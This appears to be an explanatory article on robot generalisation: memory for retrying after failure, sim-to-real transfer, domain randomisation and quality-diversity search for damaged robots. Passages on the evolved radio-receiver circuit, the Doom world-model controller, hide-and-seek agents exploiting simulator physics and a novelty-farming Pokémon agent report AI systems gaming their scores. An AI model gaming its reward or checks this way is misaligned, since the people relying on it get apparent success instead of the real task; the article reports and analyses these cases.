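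The best policy can also look wrong in every possible world. Suppose a robot faces two buttons. In one world, the left button earns 1 point and the right button loses 2. In the other, the values are swapped. Doing nothing earns 0. If the worlds are equally likely and the robot has no memory, pressing either button loses half a point on average, so its best policy is to do nothing at every step. A robot with memory could press one button, see the result and earn a point at every later step. Its first press still loses half a point on average, but the points it earns afterwards soon make up for that.

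Adding the same amount of randomness to every decision does not always help. Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row, and the exit is at either the far left or the far right. A robot without memory should choose a side at random at the first junction and then keep to it. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other nine junctions, only 39% of its trips would be free of wrong turns.

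Listing every world consistent with a robot's experience is impossible in practice, so Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on a different random sample of the training levels, and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. For every action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If all four policies choose left with 90% probability, so does the combined policy, but if two choose left and two choose right, each with 90% probability, it goes each way half the time. It therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree, which should happen mostly in unfamiliar places.

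The researchers tested LEEP on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. The researchers acknowledge that LEEP's four policies are only a rough approximation of all the possible worlds. LEEP also has no memory, so it can only break out of a repeated mistake by chance.

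### An arm that keeps missing

*MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) points out that many vision-language-action models keep nothing from earlier in the run. If an arm controlled by such a model misses a sponge without moving it and then backs away, the model's input is almost the same as before the attempt. It will probably repeat the attempt with only some random variation. Policies trained without a reward can also get stuck in this loop. A policy cloned only from successful grasps has no example of changing its approach after a miss.

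*VLCP* (2026) reports that once a model called VLA-0 began to fail, it typically stalled or repeated the same error, such as grasping just behind the object. *VLCP* proposes a system that instead rewrites its control code during a run. That system had at least one failed grasp in 55 of 75 runs and recovered in only 27.3% of those.

Retrying does little if the second attempt copies the first. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an AI model rewrites a robot's code between trials. One version of the code detected when the arm had missed a cube and tried again, but with the same 1.5-centimetre correction to its position, so it tended to miss in the same way. The AI model then changed the correction for the second attempt. This also shifted where the robot put the cube down, but after the model fixed that bug, success reached 83%. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a recovery routine that planned six grasps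 at a height of 66 millimetres, all of which jammed at 109 to 113 millimetres. A later entry in the system's written memory changed the planned height to 105 millimetres.

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *slip*, a chance error such as a slightly misplaced grasp, from a *trap*, in which the chosen approach cannot work. Repeating the action will often fix a slip, but a robot that keeps turning a key clockwise will never open a lock that turns the other way.

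### Remembering what has failed

Pala and colleagues tested a physical version of the guessing game on a simulated two-armed robot. The robot inserts two batteries, and a meter shows whether both are the right way round. After a failed test the meter returns to rest, so the current image no longer shows which arrangement the robot has tried.

One version of π₀ has a memory of fixed size. After each batch of movements, the network stores a summary of what it did and what the cameras then showed, and it reads from this memory before choosing the next batch. It also keeps a compact record of the first image. After a failed battery test, the model with memory solved the task in 20 of 23 runs, usually with one more attempt. The model without memory solved it in 8 of 20 runs and made a median of four more attempts.

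This is close to what the theory predicts, but memory did not make the grippers steadier. Over all 50 runs, success on the battery task rose only from 16% to 40%, and 25 of the 30 remaining failures involved a dropped battery. The robot also struggled with longer searches. When it had to find the right order for three coloured blocks, it built and tested a new order after only 10 of 28 rejections. Not every record of the past helps, either. A version of π₀ that received four recent images instead of the new memory solved the battery task in 4% of runs, fewer than with no history.

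On a physical robot, the memory raised the success rate from 3.3% to 26.7% across three tasks that required the robot to remember earlier positions or moves. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

Xie and colleagues measured the value of memory across repeated attempts. General-purpose AI models controlled a simulated arm in 40 tasks, each with at least one hidden trap, and had up to three attempts. In most tasks, a failed attempt returned the scene to its starting arrangement, which allowed a direct comparison between a model that remembered its failures and a fresh copy that did not:

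| Model | First attempt | Within three attempts, no memory | Within three attempts, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

Retries alone helped, probably because they gave the models another chance after a slip, and memory added more than 20 percentage points to that. Opus 5.5 solved more scenes when its memory included more kinds of information. Of the 57 scenes it failed at first, it later solved 14 with no memory, 22 with only the earlier images, 29 when it also had the robot's position and status readings, and 36 with its full history, including its own reasoning. A position reading can show that something blocked the arm when an image may not.

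### Finding out why it failed

Even with a full record of its failures, a robot may change the wrong thing. In one *LEAF* task, a card with a hidden weight at one end tipped off a shelf when the arm slid the heavy end out. The two leading models slid out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. In another task, an empty carton buckled under a stack, and the next attempt caused the same collapse in 15 of 17 cases. The models tended to adjust the speed or shift the position slightly, which would be sensible after an error in execution but doesn't help when the chosen action itself causes the failure.

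When Xie and colleagues told fresh copies of Opus 5.5 the hidden cause of an earlier failure, the success rate on a single retry rose from 43% to 93%. The model could usually make the repair once it had this information.

A robot could find the cause itself by making a movement just to gather information. In one task, models had to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid, and in 36 attempts no model removed the lid. After being told that a lid was in the way, Opus 5.5 lowered its empty gripper over the box, and the gripper stopped about two centimetres too high. The model then pushed the lid aside and placed the cubes. Although Opus 5.5 needed the hint, a robot could use the same simple test whenever a movement stops early for no visible reason.

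Xie and colleagues also gave another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, written instructions to make small, reversible tests before committing to an action, recheck completed steps, and change at least one decisive physical choice on each retry. Its success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, but its first-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%. A household robot would benefit less than the 15-point gain suggests, because someone would have to put everything back before each new attempt.

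### Practising recovery

A robot can also learn from examples how to recover from mistakes. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a policy 100 times and measured how far the gripper or object was from its proper position at each failure. They used those measurements to create new failures with similar errors, then collected demonstrations of how to correct them. While the robot works, a separate program uses the cameras to estimate the 3D positions of the gripper, object and target. If a grasp or placement has failed, the program signals the policy to adjust or repeat that step.

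On four tasks with a physical two-armed robot, this raised π₀'s average success from 30.8% to 50.0%, with 100 trials per task. The comparison policy had received the same number of extra demonstrations, but of normal movements. Simulated tests separated the effects of the two parts:

| Training and control | Average success on five simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| Extra normal demonstrations | 31.6% |
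| Monitoring program only | 35.8% |
| Recovery demonstrations only | 40.8% |
| Both | 54.8% |

The robot evidently needs to know when to recover as well as how. The errors it practises on matter too. In another set of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 56.6% of the time after practising on errors like its own, compared with 44.4% after practising on errors spread evenly over the same range.

In a separate test that started from failed situations, π₀ with the monitoring program recovered from 57.2% of simple errors, such as a missed grasp, but from only 21.2% of harder ones, such as a toppled object or an occupied target. The program checks whether a step has worked but not why it failed, so *CARE* seems better suited to simple errors than to harder ones.

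Reward can also help a robot learn to recover from failure. *FoRe* (2026) uses force readings to detect a failed grasp and then hands control to a retry policy. That policy starts as a copy of the normal grasping policy. It improves through reinforcement learning that rewards successful retries in simulated scenes where the arm has begun to move away but the object is still in its original place.

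Practice that includes only successful runs seems to help much less. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on successful runs of their trap tasks, it solved 2 of 31 new versions on the first attempt and 7 within three attempts. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that can write down that it has failed to secure an object, reopen its gripper and try again. According to the paper, doing this more reliably will require demonstrations of many kinds of failure and recovery.

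### When one policy can suit every setting

All these methods assume that some policy could handle the different settings. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) argues that a fair test of generalisation should guarantee that at least one policy is optimal in every training and test setting. Hidden physics can make that impossible. If a closed box may be empty or full, and each calls for a different lift, a policy that sees only the current image cannot choose the best lift for both. It could if it were given the box's weight or could infer it from the robot's recent movements, as some policies do to adapt to changed physics.

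The guessing game satisfies this principle, since a policy that always named the right garment would be optimal for every picture. The trained agent got stuck because it had not learned that policy. Training may therefore fail to find a policy that suits every setting, even when one exists.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that finding it can be impractical even when the settings look very similar. In the families of settings they construct, the dynamics are identical, the rewards differ only slightly, and an algorithm can solve any one setting quickly. One policy is also optimal from the starting state of all of them. Even so, finding a policy that does nearly as well on average can require a number of trial steps that grows in proportion to the smaller of

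Aᴴ and 2ᵈ

Here A is the number of possible actions, H is the number of steps in the task, and d is the number of values that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and d of at least 50, the expression comes to about 10¹⁵. The action sequences form a branching tree, and the small differences in reward are enough to hide the one path that works in every setting, so an algorithm may have to check nearly every path.

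The size of the differences is crucial. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the total reward is at most 1. If the reward at each step differs by at most 0.0001 between two settings, a policy's total reward differs by at most 0.01, so a policy that solves one setting nearly solves the other. If the reward differs by 0.01 at each step, the total can differ by as much as 1, which is the whole range.

Malik and colleagues also found that the search becomes manageable if the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state, including those a perfect run would never reach, such as the state just after the robot has knocked over the mug. Their proof also requires all the settings to share the same fully predictable dynamics, an assumption they call very restrictive in practice.

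The negative result describes the worst case and does not imply that ordinary kitchens are that hard. π0.5's results in unfamiliar homes suggest that homes share much more useful structure than these constructed examples do.

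## When the real body and floor differ from the simulator

Bird and Layzell (2002) used a computer program to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a steady wave. The program tried many ways of connecting transistors on a circuit board and kept varying the ones that scored best. According to Dharna and colleagues, circuits scored higher for producing any output, for a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and for a steady rhythm. To force an unusual solution, Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm of such a circuit.

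One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating. It worked as a radio receiver, using tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals stayed steady for that long. An oscilloscope showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit would probably have scored badly in a room without computers, because it depended on signals that the researchers had never considered part of the problem.

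*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a software version of this problem. A controller was trained for a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The controller practised only in a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings of random play to predict what the game would show next. It learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs fade as they formed, but these tricks didn't work in the real game.

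Ha and Schmidhuber then made the world model's predictions more random, so that a trick relying on one precise error would work less often:

| Randomness of the world model | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller with the best practice score played no better than a player making random moves, which survives about 210 steps. Making the model noisier lowered practice scores but produced a much better player, until the noise became too great. Results also varied a lot from run to run, so the exact best noise setting is uncertain.

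### Why robots practise in simulators

Physical robots are too slow and too fragile for most reinforcement learning. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy on 1.2 billion simulated steps in about a day on one desktop computer. At the robot's rate of 100 decisions per second, the same practice would have taken 139 days of nonstop walking. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*.

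The drawback of training in simulation is the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when the policy runs on a physical robot. Kumar and colleagues give three causes: the simulated robot differs from the real one, real ground varies more than simulated ground, and simulators reproduce contact forces and soft surfaces poorly.

Policies can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors during training. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which agents learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Other agents removed ramps by forcing them through a wall. A walking policy might exploit an error less visibly, for instance by leaning on a foot that never slips in the simulator.

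### Training on many kinds of physics

*Domain randomisation* does for physics roughly what the added noise did for the Doom controller. For each training run, the simulator draws a set of physical values λ, such as friction and mass, from a distribution P that an engineer has chosen. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return:

J_DR(π) = E[ J_λ(π) ], with λ drawn from P

Here J_λ(π) is the policy's expected return when the physics is λ. The formula resembles the epistemic POMDP's, except that the probabilities are the engineer's guess.

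For a 12-kilogram, four-legged robot, Kumar and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5, the load on its back from 0 to 6 kilograms, and the strength of its motors by up to 10% either way. Akkaya and colleagues varied many more things for their robot hand, including the size of the cube, delays in the commands, slack in the motors and noise in the sensors. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

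Randomisation also works for appearance. When the hand's vision network was trained without randomised images, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, about as bad as a random guess. With randomised images, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

Randomised physics has a cost, because a single way of moving has to work across the whole range. Suppose a robot can either stride, covering 10 metres in a run, or shuffle, covering 5. It scores a point per metre, but a fall makes the whole run worth −10. Striding causes a fall when friction is below 0.4, while shuffling is safe on every floor in the range. These are the average scores if every friction value in the range is equally likely:

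| Gait | Trained on friction from 0.5 to 0.9 | Trained on friction from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always stride | 10 | 2.5 |
| Always shuffle | 5 | 5 |
| Stride if friction is at least 0.4, otherwise shuffle | 10 | 8.1 |

A robot trained on the narrow range of friction learns to stride, and it falls when it steps on a wet tile. A robot trained on the wide range learns to shuffle if it can't detect which floor it is on, so on a dry floor it covers half the distance it could. The last row shows how much this robot would gain if it were given the friction.

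Kumar and colleagues measured this loss of performance in simulation, with test conditions slightly wider than those of training. A policy trained by randomisation alone succeeded in 62.4% of runs, while one that received the true physical values succeeded in 76.2% and walked about a fifth farther. Both had the same reward, so the difference came from the information each policy received about its surroundings.

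### Inferring the physics from recent movement

A real robot has no direct reading of friction or of its load, but it can observe their effects. If it commands a leg to move and the leg moves less than usual, the load may be heavier or the motor weaker. Kumar and colleagues built Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) on this observation. It has two stages of training, both in simulation:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a walking policy that receives the true physics. The simulator supplies 17 numbers, including the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. One network, μ, compresses them into eight numbers, z. The policy uses z, the robot's current state and its previous action to choose a target position for each of the 12 joints.
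2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z without the true physics. It receives the states and actions of the last half-second and outputs an estimate ẑ. Training reduces the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², which is possible because the simulator also knows the correct z.

On the real robot, the module updates ẑ ten times a second, and the policy acts on the latest estimate 100 times a second. Neither network trains any further.

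During the second stage, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates. These are poor at first, so the module trains on examples of stumbling as well as smooth walking.

Estimating z, as RMA does, also worked better than estimating the 17 physical values directly. The success rates in simulation were 73.5% and 56.5%, respectively. Different physical causes can have the same effect on a leg, and the policy doesn't need to distinguish between them to produce the right movement.

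When Kumar and colleagues applied the reward's full penalties for effort and jerky movement from the start, the robot learned to stay where it was. They had to begin with very small penalties and raise them gradually.

They then tested the robot on real ground it had not encountered in simulation. It crossed sand, mud and tall vegetation without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down the steps of a hiking trail, 80% crossing piles of cement and pebbles, and 90% crossing an oily plastic sheet with plastic on its feet. The robot had no camera, so it could respond to a step or a loose stone only after touching it. Sudden drops and rocks that blocked several legs sometimes caused it to fail.

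The module's contribution was clearest in the tests with added weight. With the module, the robot often managed to carry 12 kilograms, which was equal to its own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. Without it, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward once the load exceeded 8 kilograms. With the manufacturer's own controller, the robot sagged under heavy loads and eventually fell. Each figure from these indoor tests comes from at most five trials, since falls damage the robot.

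### A hand that turns a cube

Akkaya and colleagues, at OpenAI, also wanted a policy that would adjust to unknown physics. Their task was to solve a Rubik's cube with one five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. They gave the policy a memory instead of a separate module for adjusting, and trained it on physics so varied that no single way of handling the cube would always work.

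Choosing the ranges by hand had taken months in an earlier project, so the researchers automated it. Training began with one set of physical values, measured on the real hand. The program then repeatedly fixed one value, such as the cube's size, at the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well on average and narrowed it if the policy did badly.

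They compared the two approaches on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another. A perfect score was 50 in a row:

| How the ranges were set | Average score in simulation | Average score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, with much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used the hand-set ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them. That policy's simulated score of 42.5 was no indication that it would manage fewer than three turns in reality. Each real score is an average of only ten trials, but the differences are large.

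A policy that has already transferred from the simulator to a real robot can still perform much worse later. One policy from the earlier project had averaged 18.8 on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after altering the fingertips, tendons and other parts of their equipment, it averaged 4.0. They attribute the drop to these changes, since the task was the same.

In ten trials on the full cube, the best policy completed a sequence of 15 face turns 60% of the time and a sequence of 26 turns, about the most that any scramble requires, 20% of the time. In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate those angles from camera images, the rates fell to 20% and zero.

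The policy adjusted during a run. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down again and then recovered. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, although the hand never performed as well as an undamaged one. Searching a stored repertoire of movements is another way to cope with such damage.

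On the real hand, a face of the cube sometimes would not turn. The policy often shifted its grip and tried another way, but it seemed more likely to drop the cube after trying for a long time. The researchers suspect that by then the policy's memory covered only several seconds in which the cube barely moved, and no longer held the information needed to flip it, but they did not measure this.

### Correcting the simulator

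Randomisation helps a policy tolerate the gap between simulator and reality but does not shrink that gap. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, argue that randomisation is reaching its limits as tasks get harder, because wider ranges lengthen training and encourage cautious policies. They add that a module such as RMA's only picks the closest match among the physics seen in training, since the policy itself stays the same. This limit does not seem to be sharp, since one robot carried twice its training load.

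The older alternative is to measure the real robot and set the simulator's values to match. This avoids the cautious gait, but according to *World Translation* (2026), it can't represent effects that the simulator's structure leaves out. For example, if the simulator has a value for friction but none for a loose cable, more measurement won't make it model the cable.

Several recent methods therefore use real recordings to learn a correction. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, first trained a humanoid robot in simulation to copy movements from videos of people. They ran those policies on the real robot, recorded its movements, and replayed the same commands in the simulator, where the movements came out differently. They then trained a network, Δ, to adjust each command so that the simulated robot would end up where the real one had:

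s′ = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

Here, s is the current state, a is the command, f is the original simulator, and s′ is the next state. Suppose the simulator overestimates the strength of the leg motors, so the simulated robot jumps but the real one stays on the floor. The network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. The policy then trains further in this corrected simulator, with the same reward, and has to learn movements that work with weak legs. The real robot runs the new policy without the correction, because its motors are already weak.

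On the real robot, this cut the average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres during a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres during a one-legged balancing pose that was not in the real recordings. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recordings, and the fast movements being recorded overheated the motors and broke two robots. So the researchers settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the ankles.

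The balancing pose shows that a correction can help with a new movement, but *TAM* (2026) notes that such corrections are usually specific to one policy or task, and that a new policy may require new data. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds that ASAP needs recordings from each kind of hardware. This matters most for custom-built robots, because no manufacturer supplies a carefully tuned simulation for them and the gap between simulator and robot is considerably wider.

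### A spring on one leg

Dao and Fern tested what happens when a robot's body changes in a way its training did not cover. They had trained a four-legged robot with randomised body mass, joint stiffness and floor friction. Then they tied a spring between the foot and hip of one hind leg. They told the robot to walk at half a metre per second for four seconds, a distance of two metres. It drifted more than two metres off course in some tests, and failed altogether when told to walk sideways in one direction.

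Correcting the simulator required comparing real and simulated walking, which is difficult because two runs with identical commands soon diverge. The researchers therefore used a method that ignores the order of events. It collects the joint angles, joint speeds and commands from all the runs, sorts the real and simulated values separately, and measures how far apart the two sorted lists are. This method needs only the robot's own joint sensors, whereas ASAP relied on external cameras to track the robot's position.

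A small network trained on 64 four-second recordings added the missing force at the affected joint in simulation. After the robot trained further in the corrected simulator, its worst drift was about 0.4 metres.

The type of correction mattered as much as the data. In a simulated version of the spring test, adjusting only the joints' friction and inertia made the final policy far worse than leaving the simulator alone, because friction can't reproduce the effect of a spring. But when the difference was in friction and inertia, adjusting those values worked almost perfectly, and the more flexible networks brought no improvement. An engineer who doesn't know what has changed may therefore choose the wrong correction.

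*HumanoidNDM* (2026) goes further and replaces the simulator with a neural network for the final training. The network learns from real recordings how the robot responds to commands, and the policy practises in it. This is close to what Ha and Schmidhuber did, so the policy could again learn to exploit the model's errors. To reduce that risk, the method gathers real data around the current policy's movements by slowly varying the motion that the robot tries to copy. Adding random jitter to the commands instead made the real robot shake.

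The researchers attached weights to a humanoid robot and repeated each test three times. They also trained a policy in an ordinary simulator that included the exact weight:

| Added weight | Measurement | Original policy | Trained in a simulator with the weight | Fine-tuned on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg on each calf | Time balanced on one leg | 0 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s |
| 1.5 kg on the left hand | Height of the raised arm | 0.98 m | 1.43 m | 1.40 m |
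| 0.75 kg on the left hand | Gap left when capping a pen | 3.5 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

Knowing the weight was enough for the two arm movements but not for balancing. The simulator contained the right weight in the right place, so some other difference between the simulated and the real robot probably remained. Most of these results took 200 real recordings, and the method works only if the disturbance stays constant, so it would suit a robot with a permanently damaged motor better than one that keeps picking up and putting down shopping.

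### Thousands of simulated bodies at once

Developers of commercial humanoids now use randomisation too. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a three-layer control system. The top layer interprets instructions, and the middle layer turns images and touch into target joint positions. The lowest layer, System 0, sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second to follow those targets while keeping the robot balanced.

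Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 randomised environments in parallel. The system learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, so engineers did not have to write separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. Figure says System 0 transfers directly to its real robots and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In the company's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without help.

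Figure gives no failure rates for System 0, so it is unclear how often the robot loses its balance or on what kinds of floor. Good balance also did not make the whole robot general, because training the lowest layer on varied physics does not teach the upper layers where the plates go.

### What randomisation leaves out

An engineer can only vary what the simulator represents. Automatic methods widen the range of each simulated property, but a person still chooses which properties to vary, and Dao and Fern didn't include a spring on one leg. Akkaya and colleagues tried to cover unlisted effects by using randomly generated networks to disturb the simulated hand. Their real robot hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked it with a toy giraffe, though its training included none of these conditions. They didn't count how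 often it failed in these tests, which therefore show only that the hand can still work under some unplanned changes.

Randomisation also leaves the task unchanged, because the physics λ differs from run to run but every J_λ uses the same reward. Even if the designer of the mug arm varied the mug's weight and the wear in the joints during training, the arm would still take every mug to g after someone moved the shelf.

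The cube-turning hand could deal with a new scramble because its policy received each requested turn or flip as an input and had been trained on randomly chosen ones. The policy had no input for a request to put the cube down. In training, the penalty for dropping the cube was 20 points at every strength of gravity.

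## Why one best behaviour leaves nothing to fall back on

Kumar and colleagues' walking robot carried twice its training load because its one policy could adjust to the weight. Sometimes no adjustment is enough and the robot needs a different way of moving, but ordinary training leaves it with only one.

Suppose a six-legged robot learns to walk as fast as possible. It might first find a gait that reaches 0.35 metres per second while hardly using the front left leg, and later one that reaches 0.40 on all six legs. The second earns more reward, so training shifts the network towards it and the first gait disappears. If the front left leg then breaks, the robot needs the first gait but no longer has it. The reward is still correct, since the owner still wants the robot to walk fast.

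### When a score leads into a dead end

Following the score can also trap the search before it finds anything good. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. The person has to push their fingers together first to get free, which looks like a step backwards. The paper calls an objective *deceptive* if a reasonable search that follows it is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Such a search tends to end at a *local optimum*, a behaviour that every small change makes worse, even though much better behaviours exist.

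One experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot using distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of networks, copied those with the highest scores, and made random changes to the copies. In one version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so the robot had to pass through low-scoring areas to get there.

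In another version, called *novelty search*, closeness to the goal earned nothing. A network scored more if its robot finished somewhere new:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. A third version assigned scores at random.

| What the score rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
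|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding robots for finishing close to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. Every version used the same networks and algorithm, so the difference in results came from the score. Under the novelty score, once many robots had finished in a dead end, another robot that finished there scored low. A robot that turned away from the goal into a corridor where few had finished scored higher, and the algorithm developed later robots from it.

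Novelty search needs a world that limits how many useless behaviours can count as new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep finding new places outside the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and searching by the closeness score succeeded in 2. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the game Pokémon Red that earned rewards for unfamiliar screens. It left the first room and then stayed beside animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. Its designer had to raise the threshold for what counted as new.

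Novelty search also does not reward improving a behaviour once it has been found. Lehman and Stanley suggested combining it with an ordinary objective.

### Keeping the best of every kind

*Quality-diversity* algorithms make that combination. They look for many behaviours that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, introduced one called MAP-Elites and used it on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. It works like this:

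1. The designer chooses a score and a few *descriptors*, numbers that describe what a behaviour is like. For the six-legged robot, the score was the distance walked in five seconds. The six descriptors were the shares of time that each foot spent on the ground.
2. The designer divides the range of each descriptor into steps. Here there were five (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.
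3. The algorithm simulates some random gaits, 400 in this case, and files each one in the cell that matches its descriptors.
4. It picks a stored gait at random, copies it with a few random changes, and simulates the copy.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, or the copy walks faster than the gait already there, the algorithm stores the copy. Otherwise it discards it. Then it returns to step 4.

A limp therefore competes only with similar limps and never with the fastest run.

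Each gait consisted of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joints' swings. After 40 million simulated trials, which took two weeks on one 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. In a shorter comparison, MAP-Elites' fastest gait reached 0.40 metres per second, compared with 0.21 for random sampling. Cully and colleagues attribute this to similarities between good gaits, which mean that changing a good gait of one kind often produces a good gait of another.

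### Recovering from a missing leg

The simulated robot always had six working legs, so the map contained no information about damage. When the physical robot's speed drops, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how far it gets. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, leaving aside measurement noise, the rule is

new prediction for x = old prediction for x + k(x, χ) × (measured speed of χ − predicted speed of χ)

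where χ is the gait it has just tried. The factor k is 1 for that gait and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the feet differently.

Suppose gait A has a predicted speed of 0.40 metres per second but reaches only 0.10 on the damaged robot. Gait B differs from A by 25 percentage points in how much of the time one foot is on the ground. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, k is about 0.75, so B's prediction falls from 0.38 to 0.15. Gait C never puts down a foot that A keeps on the ground all the time, so k is only about 0.06 and C's prediction falls from 0.30 to 0.28. The robot tries C next. One bad trial has steered the robot away from gaits similar to A, whereas the agent that guessed garments learned nothing from a wrong answer and repeated it.

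The rule for choosing the next trial also adds a small bonus for uncertainty. The search stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait, or after 20 trials.

Cully and colleagues ran this search 40 times in each of six conditions. They compared it with a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three. The speeds are in metres per second, and those for the search are medians:

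| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The robot never had to identify the damage. In further simulations, the map was made on flat ground but also supplied gaits that beat the hand-designed one on every slope up to 20 degrees, uphill or down.

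The hand-designed gait was a weak rival, since nobody had built it to survive damage. A set of simulated tests is more informative. In these, the researchers removed each leg in turn and replaced one part of the method at a time:

| Method | Speed after 17 trials | Speed after 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map, gaits picked at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map, same kind of search but without the predicted speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
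| Map, small local improvements | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No map, same kind of search over all 36 numbers | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No map, small local improvements | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Picking gaits from the map at random recovered most of the speed, so having alternatives mattered more than searching them carefully, though the search also helped. All of these methods had the same objective, speed, so the map did not help by correcting the reward.

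But a robot can fall back on alternatives only if they exist. *Reset-free trial and error*, a later method, assumes that some good gaits for an intact robot still work after damage. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), this holds mainly for complex robots, such as humanoids and those with many legs. A simple arm, for example, has fewer alternative ways to reach a shelf.

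Even a robot arm with eight joints could not always work around a fault. Cully and colleagues tested such an arm with 14 faults, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, and had it try to drop a ball into a bin. It always succeeded with 12 of the faults. With the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, because the movements that would have worked were not in the map.

### Walking without feet

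One of the 15,625 cells was for gaits in which none of the six feet ever touches the ground. The researchers assumed it would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

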